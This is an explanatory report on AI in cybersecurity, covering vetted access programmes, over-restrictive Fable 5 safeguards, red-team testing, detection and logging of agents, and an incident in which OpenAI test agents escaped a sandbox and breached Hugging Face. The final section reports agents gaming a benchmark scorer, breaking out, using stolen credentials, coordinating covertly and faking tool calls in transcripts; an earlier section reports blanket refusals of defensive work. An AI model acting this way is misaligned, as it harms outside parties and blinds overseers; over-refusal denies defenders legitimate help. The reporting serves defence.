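| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| Specialised cyber models | No | No | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
| Advanced requests completed in OpenAI's test | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

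The test used requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. Blue barely changed the result because the model has learned to refuse some requests even when OpenAI's automated screening doesn't block them. OpenAI says that Blue removes the screening, but GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses most advanced requests. Red customers can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often.

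In one published example, a user asks for a Mac program that bypasses password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. A thief could use this program to get into someone's accounts, and a red team could use it to show a client what a thief could reach. Only GPT-5.6 Cyber answered the request.

OpenAI intends Blue for other work, such as malware analysis, so the 2.0% figure doesn't mean that it is useless. But the announcement doesn't include a completion rate for that work. The 95% figure measures how often the model answers, regardless of who is asking, so a rate that high is desirable only if OpenAI's checks on its customers are good.

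OpenAI continues to monitor verified accounts after approval, and may still block, slow or reroute a request that appears risky or ambiguous, according to its troubleshooting guide. A GPT-6 Cyber customer with zero data retention has to set up Private Safety Processing so that OpenAI can still scan for misuse. OpenAI also reserves the right to suspend a customer without a refund. It acknowledges on the application form that it doesn't expect the programme's checks to prevent all misuse.

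### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic initially gave its most capable cyber models to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. A separate programme offered verified professionals fewer interruptions on some Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three-tier version that replaced this second programme in October and includes the powerful Mythos models.

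| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer | None, and the US government takes part |

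The biggest difference from OpenAI's programme is that an independent researcher with Defense Access can use the newest Mythos model with fewer restrictions on defensive work, while one with individual Blue access can use OpenAI's newest models only with standard safeguards. Neither company lets individuals apply for its offensive tiers.

Anthropic publishes a list of the evidence it wants for Red Team Access. A company's in-house team has to prove that the company runs a serious security programme, name its leader and show its skills, for example with professional certifications. It also has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An established testing firm needs only one credential in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a software flaw.

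The list doesn't include the same confirmation of permission for testing firms, even though they usually attack other people's systems. The terms these firms accept may cover it. They also need separate approval before using the programme for clients, and Anthropic asks them how the service works and what customers receive.

Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Customers must also let it retain data unless they have an exemption.

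Both programmes can turn away honest applicants. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days, but OpenAI's August guide said that applicants couldn't retry or appeal after failing verification. The guide also disclosed that OpenAI had removed access from individual Blue accounts affected by a technical error in its verification process. OpenAI apologised and invited some of the account holders to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access.

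### The defensive work that Fable 5 blocked

Unverified users could have difficulty with much simpler tasks. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. A few trusted organisations received Mythos 5, and the public received Claude Fable 5, which had much stricter safeguards.

Security researchers complained within a day. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, who works at a security startup, said that a request to write secure code could also trigger the safeguards. He thought they mostly reacted to keywords, according to AIChief's account of the same report, though he found this understandable so soon after the launch.

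If Suiche was right that the safeguards matched the vocabulary of security work, they had the same weakness as an indicator list, because defenders use that vocabulary all the time and an attacker could presumably avoid some of it. But he was judging the system from outside, and Anthropic says it uses classifiers.

Anthropic told Fortune (2026) on 10 June that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that many of them were deliberate. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that harmful ones are less likely to get through. It calls this a safety margin, and it made Fable's much larger than any earlier model's. When the classifiers block a request to Fable, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

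A second dispute tightened the restrictions. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

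Anthropic had found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It described the work as routine cyber defence. The new classifier therefore probably denied attackers very little. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during coding and debugging.

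It is still unclear how much defensive work Fable blocked, because the researchers described individual cases and Anthropic gave no false-positive rate. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models, so the problem wasn't limited to one company. OpenAI's completion rates don't show how much defensive work models block either, because they cover advanced attack techniques and not tasks like reading a blog post.

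### Scale AI's test of 1,849 prompts

Scale AI, which tests AI models for clients including leading AI developers, measured the opposite error in a test it ran in September, described in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). Scale gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attack capability and 20 tactics for persuading a model to help. Another language model judged the answers and counted a violation if an answer was offensive in nature and specific enough to act on.

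The leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) produced a violation on 44% of the prompts, or about 810. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

These figures differ widely between the models, but a low violation rate doesn't show that a model can tell attackers from defenders, because a model that refused everything would have scored zero. Each prompt also stood alone, so the test didn't cover attackers who divide a job into harmless-looking requests, as GTG-1002 did. The 44% figure doesn't measure the share of attackers who would get what they wanted, since real attackers can rephrase a request after a refusal.

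Scale's wider method for testing models distinguishes the two errors better because it scores the request and the answer separately. Graders first decide what the user is asking for without looking at the answer, since a dangerous or harmless answer can change how malicious the question looks. They then estimate how much the answer helps by considering what the user would still need. Someone who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who gets working code only needs a target.

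The two scores together determine how serious a failure is. If a model provides a working scanner, Scale rates this as a medium problem when the user asked to check their own code and a critical problem when the user named a target. Scale scores a conversation as a whole, so three partial answers count as a complete tool if they add up to one. It writes four versions of each topic with different levels of risk and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model also fails if it refuses the legitimate versions.

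Oathout and colleagues ignore a user's claim to be a penetration tester and score what the user asks for. This is sensible for an anonymous user, who can easily lie. But a real tester also has to name a target, so an answer that Scale would rate as a critical failure could be what an authorised test requires. Verification helps because it replaces the tester's claim with evidence that an outsider can check.

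### The dispute over gating

Gating means restricting a capability to approved users. OpenAI argues that attackers will soon use AI to run attacks without human help, and that defenders have little time to prepare. It wants trusted defenders to use its best models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models. Anthropic says that strict cyber safeguards let it offer the rest of Fable's abilities to the public. On this view, the alternative to gating may be to keep the whole model private.

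In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle sets out the case for gating before arguing against it. She says the main worry is that a capable model lets many more people carry out sophisticated attacks, not that it helps government hackers, who are already skilled. Access controls may not stop the most determined attackers, but they can still raise costs, slow the spread of new techniques and buy time, much like export controls on advanced hardware.

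The time is valuable only if people use it to fix things. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, Patch the Planet, a project OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, had found 1,885 possible issues in open-source software by early November, and maintainers had accepted 458 patches. Some findings may be wrong and one patch can fix several issues, so these figures don't show how many issues were still open. But finding flaws was clearly faster than getting fixes accepted, and Baloo points out that volunteer maintainers are already overwhelmed with AI-generated reports.

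She argues that gating hurts defenders more than attackers. Defenders are usually short of time, staff and tools, and have to work within budgets and purchasing rules. A large bank can hire more people if it can't use a model, but a small company or town council may have no substitute. She compares gating to the 1990s export controls on encryption, which she says mainly delayed defenders. She thinks policymakers should weigh a tool's total benefit to defence against its advantage to attackers, instead of only considering whether it could help an attacker.

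Attackers can also use models without access restrictions. Baloo advises security chiefs to assume that their adversaries have capable models and prepare accordingly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) argues that better software around a cheap model can make up for much of the difference in capability. It cites a company in Prague that used a much smaller model to replicate the few Anthropic cyber capabilities that outsiders could verify.

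Scale's 44% figure partly supports this argument. It shows that an open-weight model will often answer harmful requests, but not that its answers are as good as those of the best closed models. Gating helps most when the restricted model can do something that no freely available model can, and does little good for tasks that any model can do. Anthropic's own tests suggest that the Amazon case involved such a task. The evidence therefore supports gating only the most advanced capabilities more than it supports Fable's large safety margin.

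In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published in September, OpenAI announced a $1 billion programme of subsidised access, training and support to reduce the burden on small defenders. State and local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers can register their interest. This should help with cost, but eligibility rules are also an obstacle. A freelance tester can't apply for OpenAI's or Anthropic's offensive tier. Under Anthropic's rules, a new testing firm without an accreditation or similar credential would need at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old.

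### Permission for the target

A passport can prove a tester's identity, and an accreditation can show that her firm does real security work, but neither shows that the owner of a particular server has agreed to an attack. A tester with Red access would have the same verified status whether she was attacking a client's web shop with permission or a former employer's systems without it.

OpenAI states that approval doesn't authorise activity outside systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. Its rules also forbid testers from exceeding that permission, including by leaving the agreed scope. However, customers only promise to follow these limits, and OpenAI's published requirements don't include sending it the rules of engagement for each test. Anthropic requires in-house teams to confirm advance approval, but this is also a promise about how the team works and doesn't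 prove that it has permission to test a particular target.

Some attackers might also qualify with real credentials. Anthropic accepts bug-bounty hunters for Defense Access, and one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have earned bounties from companies they had extorted. If the claim was true, a check of their work could have found a real record of reporting flaws.

A provider could ask customers to list the targets and dates of each test, then compare the list with their requests to the model. This would catch a tester who strayed from the list, and the provider could contact a system's owner if it doubted that the tester had permission. But a dishonest customer could submit a false list, and checking every list with the owners would be slow. Customers would also have to tell an AI company which systems their clients are worried about.

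OpenAI instead advises customers to write down which systems and actions are authorised, and offers settings that can enforce those limits on its coding agent. These measures help prevent mistakes, but the operator chooses the limits, as with Cobalt Strike's guardrails.

Verification still helps after an attack. If a victim complains and the provider can link the requests to an account, it knows whom to question. OpenAI's contract makes the customer responsible for everything done with its credentials. A real testing firm could lose its business if it were caught misusing its access, but the prospect of being caught may not deter someone who used a stolen identity or lives beyond the reach of the police.

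### Stolen accounts

A thief who takes over a verified account gains the access its owner was vetted for, which makes the account more valuable than an ordinary one.

Both companies have therefore tightened account security along with identity checks. OpenAI's physical keys stop a thief who has only a password, but may not stop one who controls a computer where the owner is already logged in. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks that API requests come from approved internet addresses. A stolen credential should fail from the thief's own machine but could still work from inside the customer's network.

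Anthropic limits how long a stolen API key is useful. Defense Access keys in its developer console must expire within seven days, and Anthropic will stop allowing them on 15 December. The two higher tiers already require customers to disable API keys. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average. The limit would have made GTG-50029's month-long campaign on stolen keys harder, but many of the attacks in Anthropic's reports took only hours.

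Customers have to tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect somebody else is using their access. They may not notice straight away, so the provider still has to look for behaviour that doesn't fit the account.

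## Recognising AI agents on company computers and shared servers

An AI company can monitor the requests that reach its models, but it usually can't see everything an agent does on the computer where it runs. The computer's owner can see more, but often doesn't know the agent is there, because employees install or write AI tools without telling the IT department.

### Finding agents that nobody approved

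In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) investigate whether a company can find unapproved agents on its Windows computers. They count software as an agent only if it acts on a language model's output rather than just displaying it. Most of the users they have in mind want to work faster. These users aren't hiding anything and may not know that their employer has a list of approved tools.

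Canale and Soulis sort agents and related software into nine classes: command-line coding agents, desktop agents, AI code editors, assistants inside ordinary code editors, programs that run models locally, AI browsers, development frameworks, home-made agents, and supporting software such as tool servers. They also list six kinds of trace: the identity of the program file, running processes, network connections, installation records, settings, and usage history.

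Claude Code left all six kinds of trace on the test laptop. A short home-made Python script that imitated an agent left only two, a connection to Anthropic's servers and a command shell (a program that runs typed commands). An inventory of installed software would show only Python for the script, and many developers have Python anyway.

The program Agent Detector scans a computer once an hour. It uses a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for the addresses and domains of AI services. If an unknown program connects to one of these services and has also started a shell, Agent Detector reports a probable agent. It doesn't read prompts or block anything, but it shows the user a notice about the company's AI policy, which they must acknowledge.

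### The behavioural twin

The catalogue is partly an indicator list, and Canale and Soulis use a pair of Python scripts to explain why they need one. Both scripts contact an outside service every five seconds and send a harmless command to a shell each time. One contacts Anthropic's model service and stands in for an agent. The other, which they call the agent's behavioural twin, is an ordinary automation script that contacts PyPI, a public index of Python software.

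Write β for everything a detector can observe about a program's behaviour, and ι for the identity of the program and the services it contacts. For an agent a and its twin b:

β(a) = β(b), but ι(a) ≠ ι(b)

A detector f that uses only behaviour must give the harmless script and the agent the same result, because f(β(a)) = f(β(b)). At any threshold, it either flags the script or misses the agent. Only the name or address of the remote service distinguishes this pair.

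That holds for exact twins, but real agents and automation scripts usually differ in other ways. For example, a model often sends its answer a few words at a time, which affects the timing of the traffic. Canale and Soulis accept that a more sophisticated behavioural detector could use such differences, but they tested only simple rules about processes and connections.

### Twelve agents and nine harmless programs

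The evaluation consisted of short episodes on one laptop, repeated five times. Twelve episodes contained synthetic agents. Nine contained harmless programs: three behavioural twins, five ordinary developer jobs, and a script that had inherited an AI-related setting. Three more contained AI software that wasn't an agent, such as a script that called a model but had no tools. Canale and Soulis left these three out of the main scores.

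The table compares the precision and recall (the share of agents found) of Agent Detector and three simpler rules. The first rule looks for the file names of known AI tools. The second flags an interpreter (a program that runs scripts, such as Python) if it has an encrypted web connection and has started a shell. The third applies the same test to any program.

| Detector | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, out of 9 | Recall | Precision |
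|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known file names | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Any-program rule | 10 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine package installation. Outside the episodes, the any-program rule also flagged the code editor VS Code and Windows Explorer.

Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its accuracy, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected the detector after seeing its mistakes on some of the episodes used to score it. They also counted an agent as found if the detector caught it in most runs, and it caught two of the twelve agents in only three runs out of five. It raised no false alarms in nine trials, but its true false-alarm rate on similar programs could still be as high as about a third.

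The precision figures also depend on how many twins the test includes. Without the three twins, the interpreter rule would have flagged nine agents and one harmless program, for a precision of 0.90. In a company where ordinary scripts greatly outnumber agents, precision could be far below 0.69.

### Agents that the detector misses

An agent that uses a model on the same computer doesn't need an outside connection. Agent Detector found the one such agent in the test by recognising the usual settings of a popular local program, so it could miss a less typical installation.

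Relays can hide an agent because they pass requests to a model under their own names. Agent Detector missed an agent whose relay was neither in the catalogue nor declared in the computer's settings. The behavioural rules flagged that agent, but they would have flagged its twin too. Agent Detector also missed an agent inside a virtual machine and one that had finished before the scan.

The timing of scans may matter more in everyday use. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector has to check which domain names the computer has recently looked up. For the four such services in the test, records of these lookups lasted at most five minutes, so an hourly scan would usually miss an agent that had kept one connection open for longer than that.

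Anthropic has its own address range, which avoids this problem. However, 40 scans at random moments detected an agent that closed its connection between requests only 15 times. If the agent worked all day, at least one of eight hourly scans would probably detect it (1 − 0.625⁸, or about 98%, if the scans are independent), but a ten-minute job would be easy to miss.

These gaps are tolerable if the aim is to tell well-meaning employees about a policy, but more serious if an intruder is running the agent. Canale and Soulis say they didn't design the program for people who deliberately hide. The program also has drawbacks for honest users. Its notice returns every hour while an unapproved agent remains, even after the user has acknowledged it, and its records gradually show when each person works with AI.

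### Security alerts caused by coding agents

An unapproved agent may only be breaking an IT policy. Agents normally act with their user's access rights, so even an approved one can cause harm. For example, if a developer asks an agent to test a website, it may open the login data saved in the developer's browser, as a password thief would.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of alerts from the company's Windows security software in June 2026. Rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of blocked AI agent activity, counted by number of machines. Rules against suspicious ways of running programs accounted for another 28.8%. In one case, Claude Code used a browser-automation add-on that decrypted sensitive browser data. Sophos considered this almost certainly benign but thought it was right to block it.

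In another case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download Python from its official website with a Windows program that intruders often use for downloads. When Sophos blocked the attempt, Codex tried several variations and then a second Windows program, which Sophos also blocked. The episode took about ten minutes.

Trying another tool after a block used to be a good sign of a human intruder. Suppose it happens in 30% of intrusions and 0.1% of ordinary work sessions, which makes it 300 times as likely in an intrusion. If coding agents raise the second figure to 3%, it is only 10 times as likely. The clue is still useful, but the defender needs more supporting evidence.

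Sophos doesn't say how many machines were involved or what share of all its alerts came from agents, so the figures don't show how often security software interrupts developers. Sophos calls the analysis a first pass and says the change isn't large yet.

Ignoring every alert from a coding agent would be a mistake, however. In July 2026, Elastic investigated a developer's Mac that was running Claude Code. Noisy alerts connected with AI tools were followed by signs that something was sending out credentials and had been set to start automatically. The investigators had to connect several alerts to see the sequence. Sophos recommends adjusting some rules for known agents but keeping others, such as those that detect the decryption of saved passwords, which is risky whoever does it.

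### What to log when agents share an account

A laptop usually has one main user, but a server may run agents for dozens of people through a single account. If the log records only the account, nobody can tell whose agent did what. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passes a task to another, which retrieves sensitive data from an outside service. The paper points out that a log can record the second agent's request without showing that the first agent started the task.

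*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) shows that more careful analysis of a log can't always recover which events belong to the same task. In its example, an agent reads two documents, searches a Slack channel, posts a draft there and writes a report. Grouping the events by time suggests one task, by tool two, and by trace (a number that links the steps of one process) five, and the log is consistent with all three interpretations.

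Their solution is to record the task when the agent acts. Each request to use a tool passes through a gateway, which adds an identifier for the task. The minimum record contains:

- the time and an event number
- the user who delegated the task, and the task's identifier
- the agent
- the tool and the kind of action, such as reading or sharing

If an agent starts a helper, the log links the helper's work to the original task. The gateway should fill in the user and task itself, because an agent could report them wrongly.

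Other proposals are more demanding. *SARC* (2026) separates the agent that planned an action from the one that carried it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording the inputs and results of tool calls as well as the agent's reasoning. It makes whoever coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the records consistent across organisations. In May, six cyber agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to TechInformed, operators should monitor prompts, tool calls, memory and decisions under this guidance, and log changes in identity and privileges.

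The basic record adds little overhead. In Mishra and Sharad's small test, it increased each log entry from 341 to 588 bytes and usually delayed a tool call by less than 0.3 milliseconds. Storing prompts and results adds more overhead and puts confidential material into the log. The gateway also can't record anything an agent does without going through it.

### One password search, two tasks

In an invented example, a software company runs its coding agents through a shared account called "builder". One morning, two agents search the code of the company's web shop for the word "password".

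| | Requested audit | Unrequested search |
|---|---|---|
| Account | builder | builder |
| Tool call | Search all files for "password" | Search all files for "password" |
| Agent | Agent 17 | Agent 23 |
| User | Security engineer | Web developer |
| Task | List the passwords exposed in the code | Fix the layout of the checkout page |
| Next tool call | Write a list of the affected files | Log in to the customer database with a password it found |

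An ordinary log might contain only the first two rows, which are identical. If the log also records the user and task, a defender can quickly close the audit alert and look more closely at Agent 23.

The unrequested search alone doesn't prove misuse, since Agent 23 may have needed a test account to view the checkout page. Logging in to the customer database is much harder to justify, because fixing a layout doesn't require customers' data. The developer may have asked for the login in a later message, or the agent may have strayed from its task on its own. An attacker could also have hidden an instruction in a file that the agent read (prompt injection). The prompts and the files the agent read could help distinguish these explanations. Mishra and Sharad's basic record isn't enough to do so, because it links actions to tasks but doesn't show intent.

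They also sketch a detector that records which tools, actions and types of data an agent uses early in a task, then flags a risky addition that nobody has approved. It would probably flag the database login but could miss the password search, because the basic record might show only that an agent had searched a code repository, which coding agents do all the time. The log needs to include the search terms to show the difference, but the company should hide any passwords in the results so that attackers can't get them by stealing the log.

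The engineer asked only for a list, so Agent 17 would exceed the audit's scope if it tried the passwords on the database. A dishonest developer could also describe a search as an audit, much as GTG-1002's operators told Claude they were testers. Approval from the security team would be better evidence of a real audit than the wording of the request.

### Giving each agent its own identity

If each agent had its own identity, the company could at least tell Agent 17 and Agent 23 apart. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project on this at NIST, the US standards agency. The project would distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user who delegated the work, and record the agent's actions under its own identity.

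Several existing standards could help. OAuth lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running software, and SCIM automates account creation and removal.

If 500 developers each start 20 agent tasks a day and every task gets its own identity, the company has to issue and cancel 10,000 identities a day. Software can do most of this, but an intruder could use any credential that it fails to cancel. Giving each agent a permanent identity is simpler, but the log must then include a task identifier to separate the jobs that one agent does for different people.

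Deciding what each agent may do is harder. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. An agent will keep stopping to ask for approval if its limits are too strict, but limits that are too loose can let the layout agent reach the customer database. *SARC* proposes giving a helper agent only the rights shared by everyone above it in the chain, so that it can't gain access its user never had.

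An identity doesn't show that the user authorised a particular action, either. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note that an agent can hold a valid credential without permission for the request it is making. They recommend checking permission at each tool call. After reviewing 89 sources, they found few documented systems that reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let someone challenge it afterwards.

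NIST's work is at an early stage. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft received over 600 formal responses, and scheduled a talk on the next steps for 10 November. NIST's recommendations will mainly help with agents that a company sets up itself. A home-made script that runs under an employee's login won't have a separate identity, so the company would still need something like Agent Detector to find it.

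## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's test agents

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. OpenAI had authorised the test, but it hadn't planned an attack on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to one. A company that logs every tool call can trace an action to one of its own agents, but the owner of a server attacked by somebody else's agent doesn't have those logs.

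### From a hacking exercise to a real intrusion

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. To pass, an agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke into the exercise's target. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be very persistent, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol.

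Some of the exercises appear to have had no solution, and agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They could reach one shared service, a store of software packages, and they used previously unknown flaws in it to get onto the internet. There they found publicly exposed login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run commands on 41 of its production workers (programs that process datasets), gain administrator-level control of a cluster of machines and download four private code repositories.

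The agents also left each other messages in the package store, although OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. In both OpenAI's account and the researchers', the agents were seeking a better test score. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for the exercises' solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

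### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company discovered the compromise when this system connected several signals. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials.

Hugging Face published a much longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the consultancy noze, reports about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, 44% of them on the 11th. It also reports that several layers of Hugging Face's security produced signals during the attack, but that nothing combined them or raised their severity in time. This is compatible with the first account if the system connected the signals late. The last action came at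 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access.

The attack's scale made it harder to understand. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* relays Hugging Face's explanation that thousands of failed attempts made it hard to pick out the route that worked. The agents kept trying new routes after a human intruder would usually have given up or been caught.

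However, Hugging Face could not have seen all the actions in this total at the time. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a security vendor, explains that investigators also used logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over. Most of the 3,779 actions from 9 July concerned the escape from OpenAI's sandbox, so Hugging Face's own sensors probably recorded few of them.

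Lists of bad addresses were little use because the agents sent their commands through public services with good reputations, including Hugging Face itself. A compromised worker fetched a command file from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results there. Workers normally read datasets, so the destination looked ordinary. The timing was more revealing. At that rate, one worker would fetch the same file 17,280 times a day, at intervals as regular as those of a Cobalt Strike Beacon without jitter.

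The agents had also encoded much of what they stole. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets until investigators worked out the encoding. That is too few for a company deciding which passwords to replace, but it could be enough to trigger an alarm, because even one production password in a public dataset is a good reason to alert someone immediately.

Elastic matches each stage of the intrusion to behavioural rules already in its products, such as those for stolen credentials and movement between clusters. This supports the idea that familiar detections still apply when the attacker is an agent. But Elastic sells those products and matched the rules after the fact, and their alerts might have gone unread at the time.

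To investigate the intrusion, Hugging Face first sent the attack logs to commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real exploits. Defenders had complained about the same problem with Fable. noze names the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Verified access might have avoided the refusals. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

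### Whether the traces pointed to a test

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that the attacker was an autonomous agent system. It thought somebody had built the system on security research software, but it didn't know which model was involved. It reported the intrusion to the police. OpenAI publicly identified itself as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

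Three clues suggested that the intrusion came from a test. The software looked like a research tool. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to contain challenges and solutions for ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. Hugging Face also found the address of OpenAI's package store during its investigation.

Each clue also had another explanation. Criminals such as GTG-50020 also use open-source penetration-testing software. Someone who wanted to cheat on a benchmark or sell the answers would steal the same datasets. OpenAI could have been another victim, since the agents were already routing traffic through a machine that an unrelated customer had rented from the cloud provider Modal.

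Hugging Face therefore couldn't have told from behaviour alone that a tester had lost control of its agents. The clues did give it a reason to phone OpenAI, but it isn't clear when Hugging Face first noticed the address, so it may not have had that reason until late in the investigation.

### What OpenAI's monitoring recorded

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The dates and responses below come from its technical report.

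| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | No response reported |
| 27 June | An ExploitGym run scanning the research network and using the package store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An outage of the package store, with signs that somebody had administrator-level control | Took the store offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known flaws and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
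| 11–13 July | No alert reported | Nothing |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity in the package store | Began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | Contacted Hugging Face |

In June, the monitoring tool correctly detected a scan, and the responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. OpenAI doesn't explain why they let the run continue, but an authorised hacking test would readily explain a scan. The responders also needed to check whether the exercise included the research network, which it did not. A company creates the same blind spot when it exempts a penetration tester's laptop from alerts.

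After the July outage, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found, but its incident-response leaders didn't realise how important the message board was. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

OpenAI reports no alert for the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which wasn't one of the steps that led to Hugging Face. If the agents hadn't attacked OpenAI's systems that day, the company might have taken much longer to connect its test to the break-in.

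Attribution then depended on matching indicators. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. The address of the package store and an account on another service also matched.

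That was about nine days after the agents first read a file from Hugging Face's production systems, and a week after Hugging Face shut them out. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Searching OpenAI's test records for "Hugging Face" on 17 July could have shortened the delay by several days.

### Records that the agents could alter

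OpenAI says a monitor that reads the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before acting) would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI made the claim in hindsight and gives no false-alarm rate. Wijk and colleagues couldn't check it, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how effective its safeguards were.

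Records of the agents' actions were less reliable. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and found at least 96 in which an agent had faked a tool call, so the transcript showed one command while another ran. The fakes they found were small experiments, and setting them up left visible traces. The researchers warn that they may have missed larger ones, partly because they had to rely on other AI models to read most of the material.

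OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two statements conflict unless the monitors use a different record from the transcripts OpenAI supplied. A company can reduce the risk of log manipulation by recording tool calls at a gateway outside the agent's machine, although these agents also broke out of their containers and attacked the services around them.

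### Why scope is a better test than purpose

Nobody seems to have wanted to harm Hugging Face. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

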